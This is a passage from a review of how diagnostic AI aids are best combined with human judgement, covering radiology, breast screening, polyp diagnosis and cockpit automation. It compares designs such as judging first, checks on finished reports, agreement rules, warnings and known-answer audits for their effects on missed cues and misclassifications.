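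Judging first took no longer in that study, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first felt that the AI slowed them down, and they found it useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The delay is clearer on CT scans. According to *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of lung nodule studies, reporting was faster when radiologists saw the AI's output at once and slower when they read the scan first. In the two studies that compared the orders, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when radiologists read first.

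"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing can also make people ignore good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same problem among experts, who used an AI less after making their own judgment, even when the AI was more accurate.

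When the aid is a language model, the person's first answer can also influence the aid. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to get the AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. The system then wrote a summary comparing the two diagnoses. Clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% accurate when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

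Everett and colleagues also looked for signs of copying in 58 cases. When the AI went second, its supposedly independent answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI given the clinician's answer may repeat the clinician's mistake and so appear to confirm it. A hospital could avoid this risk and keep the benefit of a first judgement by hiding the clinician's answer from the model until both have answered.

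### Checks on finished reports

A hospital can also hide the software's output until the radiologist has finished the report. Topff and colleagues tested this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One algorithm looked for abnormalities in each image, and another extracted the findings from the written report. The system flagged any potentially important abnormality that it found in the image but not in the report.

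The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21%. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed them in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules and six collapsed lungs. That is one confirmed miss for every 151 flags, and each confirmed miss took on average less than nine minutes of the first reviewer's time.

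The review was quick because most flags were obviously wrong. However, the hospitals' radiologists saw only the 47 cases that the first reviewer had kept, so the study can't show how many of the 5,242 rejected cases were real misses. The first reviewer also had no access to patients' earlier images.

This check mainly catches missed cues. Topff and colleagues point out that if a report describes a nodule but wrongly calls it benign, the report matches the image and the system raises no flag. The system can still catch a misclassification if the radiologist dismissed the nodule and left it out of the report, but a reviewer can't tell from the report alone whether the radiologist dismissed the nodule or missed it.

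Breast screening software can catch more misclassifications if it checks the decision whether to recall a woman instead of the wording of a report. In the GEMINI study, the software flagged 1,345 women whom two readers had decided not to recall. Radiologists reviewed these cases again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. Four of the 11 cases had already gone to arbitration, in which further readers settle doubtful cases. In those four, someone had probably noticed something suspicious that the arbiters judged harmless, although it may have been a different spot from the cancer. The other seven cancers could have been either omissions or misclassifications.

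In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, nearly two-thirds of these reviews lasted 30 seconds or less. Radiologists recalled under 1% of the women after those short reviews, compared with 31% after reviews of two to five minutes. But three of the 11 cancers came from the shortest reviews, so a programme could not safely skip the cases that look easy.

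The study by Topff and colleagues can't show whether readers take less care when they expect a later check, because it used reports that radiologists had already written. GEMINI's readers knew about the check, and they found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women before it, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. The higher rate doesn't suggest carelessness, but pandemic delays to screening could also have left more cancers to find.

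### Accepting a label only when both agree

Researchers in Montreal propose using disagreement to decide which polyp diagnoses need checking. In *Implementation strategies to optimize diagnostic accuracy of computer-assisted optical polyp diagnosis*, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) tested a rule for polyps of 5 mm or less. The on-screen diagnosis replaces the laboratory's only if the endoscopist and the software agree.

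| | Endoscopist without software | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 378 | 439 |
| Labelled on screen | 378 | 326 |
| Left for the laboratory | 0 | 113 (26%) |
| Accuracy of on-screen labels | 76.7% | 82.8% |

The comparison favours the rule because polyps that prompt disagreement tend to be difficult, and the rule removes them from the count. The endoscopists without software had to label every polyp. If they had also sent 113 of the 439 polyps to the laboratory, chosen at random, about 76 of the remaining 326 labels would have been wrong, compared with 56 under the rule. They would probably have done better by sending the polyps they were least sure about, and perhaps as well as the rule.

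Agreement is also weaker evidence here than it could be, because the endoscopists saw the software's label before they gave their own. Suppose two judges choose between two labels, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

P(correct | agree) = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

If the aided endoscopists and the software were each as accurate as the unaided endoscopists (76.7%) and made their errors independently, they would agree on 64% of polyps and be right about 92% of those. In Montreal, they agreed on 74% and were right about 83% of those. The comparison is rough, because the software's accuracy may have differed from 76.7% and polyps can have more than two labels. Still, it suggests that endoscopists accepted some of the software's mistakes or that both misjudged the same polyps. If endoscopists recorded their diagnosis first, agreement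 would be stronger evidence that the diagnosis was right, but the laboratory would probably receive more polyps.

The rule can't help with polyps that nobody noticed. It could also encourage endoscopists to agree with the software if sending a polyp to the laboratory is a nuisance. Online workers in the study by Beck and colleagues similarly rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type a correction.

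### Accountability, training and a second person

If people rely on an aid too much because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable might make them check it more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, so asking people afterwards what they saw is an unreliable way to investigate an error.

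Having money at stake may change whether people consult an aid. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake, and they were more willing to give no answer. Someone who doesn't consult the aid avoids its wrong labels but also gets no help with anything they overlooked.

The training in Skitka's second cockpit experiment reduced commission errors but did not prevent omission errors. Students who learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students who were told only that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer than after ordinary training. Neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference to commission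 errors.

The training may have helped only with commission errors because a student who gets a wrong instruction knows what to check and when, while a student facing an unannounced event does not. The training probably worked by making students look at the gauges, and may do less for someone who looks but misjudges what they see.

A second reader helps in breast screening, so it is surprising that the co-pilots did not help. Kunar describes earlier work in which two people searching the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. When they worked together, they became better at telling cancers from other things, and when they worked separately, they became less reluctant to report a cancer. But sharing a task can make each person less attentive. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen, and those working in groups of three made more than twice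 as many errors as those working alone. The pilot and co-pilot also relied on the same aid, so a missing alert could mislead both of them. A second person who can't see the aid's output might be more useful, but the cockpit experiment did not test this.

### Explanations, uncertainty and warnings

More information about an AI's answer can make decisions worse. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* reports that optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of responses without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis and 68% when they also saw its segmentation, an outline of the structures it had identified. This shows that an outline can fail to warn people that an answer is doubtful and may even make the answer more convincing. The researchers deliberately used ambiguous AI outputs, so the result doesn't show that such outlines usually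 do harm.

Confidence scores should in theory help, because they show which answers need more checking. The veterinary radiologists saw a score for every finding, plus a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 48% of findings that scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those that scored between 55% and 59%. The radiologists who made their own judgment first reported 40% and 25%, so findings above and below the 60% threshold also differed in other ways. After adjustment for the scores, the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points for those who saw the output at once and 11 for the others. The triangle evidently had an effect that the scores did not justify, because a finding at 60% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%.

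Marks on the image could cause a similar problem by drawing attention to themselves. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the mammogram that said a cancer might be present, and varied how certain the message sounded. Changing the message affected how well people detected cancers. According to AuntMinnie, Gommers' team is studying what radiologists do when the AI is uncertain, for instance because the image quality is poor.

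A simpler approach is to warn people that the aid makes mistakes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments on this, each with 40 people without medical training. In the first, half of the participants read that the software's red boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer. This mild warning made no difference to misses, false alarms or wrong labels.

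The first experiment is unusual because it counted missed cues and misclassifications separately. Participants first said whether they saw a lump and then, if they did, whether it was cancerous or benign. When the box was in the wrong place, they missed more cancers and, among those they did report, mislabelled more as benign. Kunar and Watson suggest that a lump outside the box may look harmless by comparison, although they have not found this effect in all their experiments.

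In the other two experiments, some participants read a stronger warning that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning raised fewer false alarms, and they missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. They did not miss more of the correctly marked cancers, so they evidently did not ignore the boxes completely. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

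The warning did not reduce misses of unmarked cancers in either experiment, so there is no sign that it prevents omission errors caused by a missing mark. Nobody received neutral instructions, so it is also unclear how much of the difference came from the warning and how much from encouraging the other group. It would also make little sense for a hospital to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it.

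### Audits with known answers

A design that works in a trial can stop working when a hospital updates its equipment or its patients change. Hall quotes Clauser's recommendation that hospitals regularly test their AI on a separate set of images that represents their own patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists may not notice a change in performance if they are used to an AI that works well.

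*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, reports one such change. Images in live use differed enough from earlier ones to require new thresholds. GEMINI's software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study at the same centre, possibly because the mammography machines had been updated.

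*ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommends monitoring recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates after introducing AI. A sudden change in these rates can reveal a problem, but none of them includes the cancers that everyone missed. Testing the software alone also can't show what radiologists do when it fails.

A hospital could measure both errors by mixing images with known answers into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did to study the effect of prevalence. The set would need cancers that the software marks correctly, cancers it fails to mark and cancers it wrongly scores as harmless. Readers would mark every spot they considered, including those they dismissed. The hospital could then count a missed cue when a reader left a cancer unmarked, and a misclassification when a reader marked a cancer but dismissed it. However, marking takes time and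 could make readers search more carefully, as thinking aloud did in the experiment by Berbaum and colleagues.

Counting omission and misclassification errors separately matters because they need different remedies. If readers overlook the cancers that the software fails to mark, the hospital could hide the software's output until after a first reading. If readers see those cancers but dismiss them, they need help with judgement, such as training on similar cases or a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the AI's score.

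Measuring individual readers this way would be difficult. Estimating a miss rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 80 cancers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations a year sees about 30 real cancers if prevalence is 0.6%. Adding 80 more would nearly quadruple the prevalence, which could make the radiologist miss fewer cancers than usual. Pooling results from many readers would require fewer added cases per reader but would hide differences between readers.

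### The designs compared

In the table, T marks an effect that researchers measured in an experiment or clinical study, and R marks one that rests on reasoning.

| Design | Missed cues | Misclassifications | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI after a first judgement | Fewer when the aid marks the wrong place, more when it marks the right one (T) | Fewer wrong labels accepted, more correct ones rejected (T) | Slower on CT scans, no clear change on animal X-rays (T) |
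| AI only on request | More than with marks shown at once (T) | Fewer if the aid scores spots that the person queries (T) | Fewer false marks to examine (R) |
| AI check on finished reports | Fewer (T) | No change if the report calls the finding benign (R) | 151 flags per confirmed miss (T) |
| AI check on recall decisions | Fewer (R) | Probably fewer, from four cancers that had gone to arbitration (T) | 122 extra reviews per cancer (T) |
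| Agreement rule for polyps | No change (R) | Fewer among accepted labels, though shared mistakes remain (T) | A quarter of tiny polyps still go to the laboratory (T) |
| Second person with the same aid | No clear change (T) | Little change if the aid misleads both (R) | A second person's time (R) |
| Training about both kinds of error | Fewer after wrong instructions, no clear change when the aid is silent (T) | Little change if the person lacks the skill to judge the sign (R) | Training and extra checking (R) |
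| Strong warning about the aid | Fewer after misplaced marks if targets are common, no clear change if they are rare (T) | Unknown; a mild warning had no effect (T) | Fewer false alarms to follow up (T) |
| Outlines added to an AI diagnosis | Unknown | More when the AI's output is ambiguous (T) | More to look at (R) |
| Audit with known answers | Fewer only if the hospital acts on the results (R) | Fewer only if the hospital acts on the results (R) | Extra cases to read and mark (R) |
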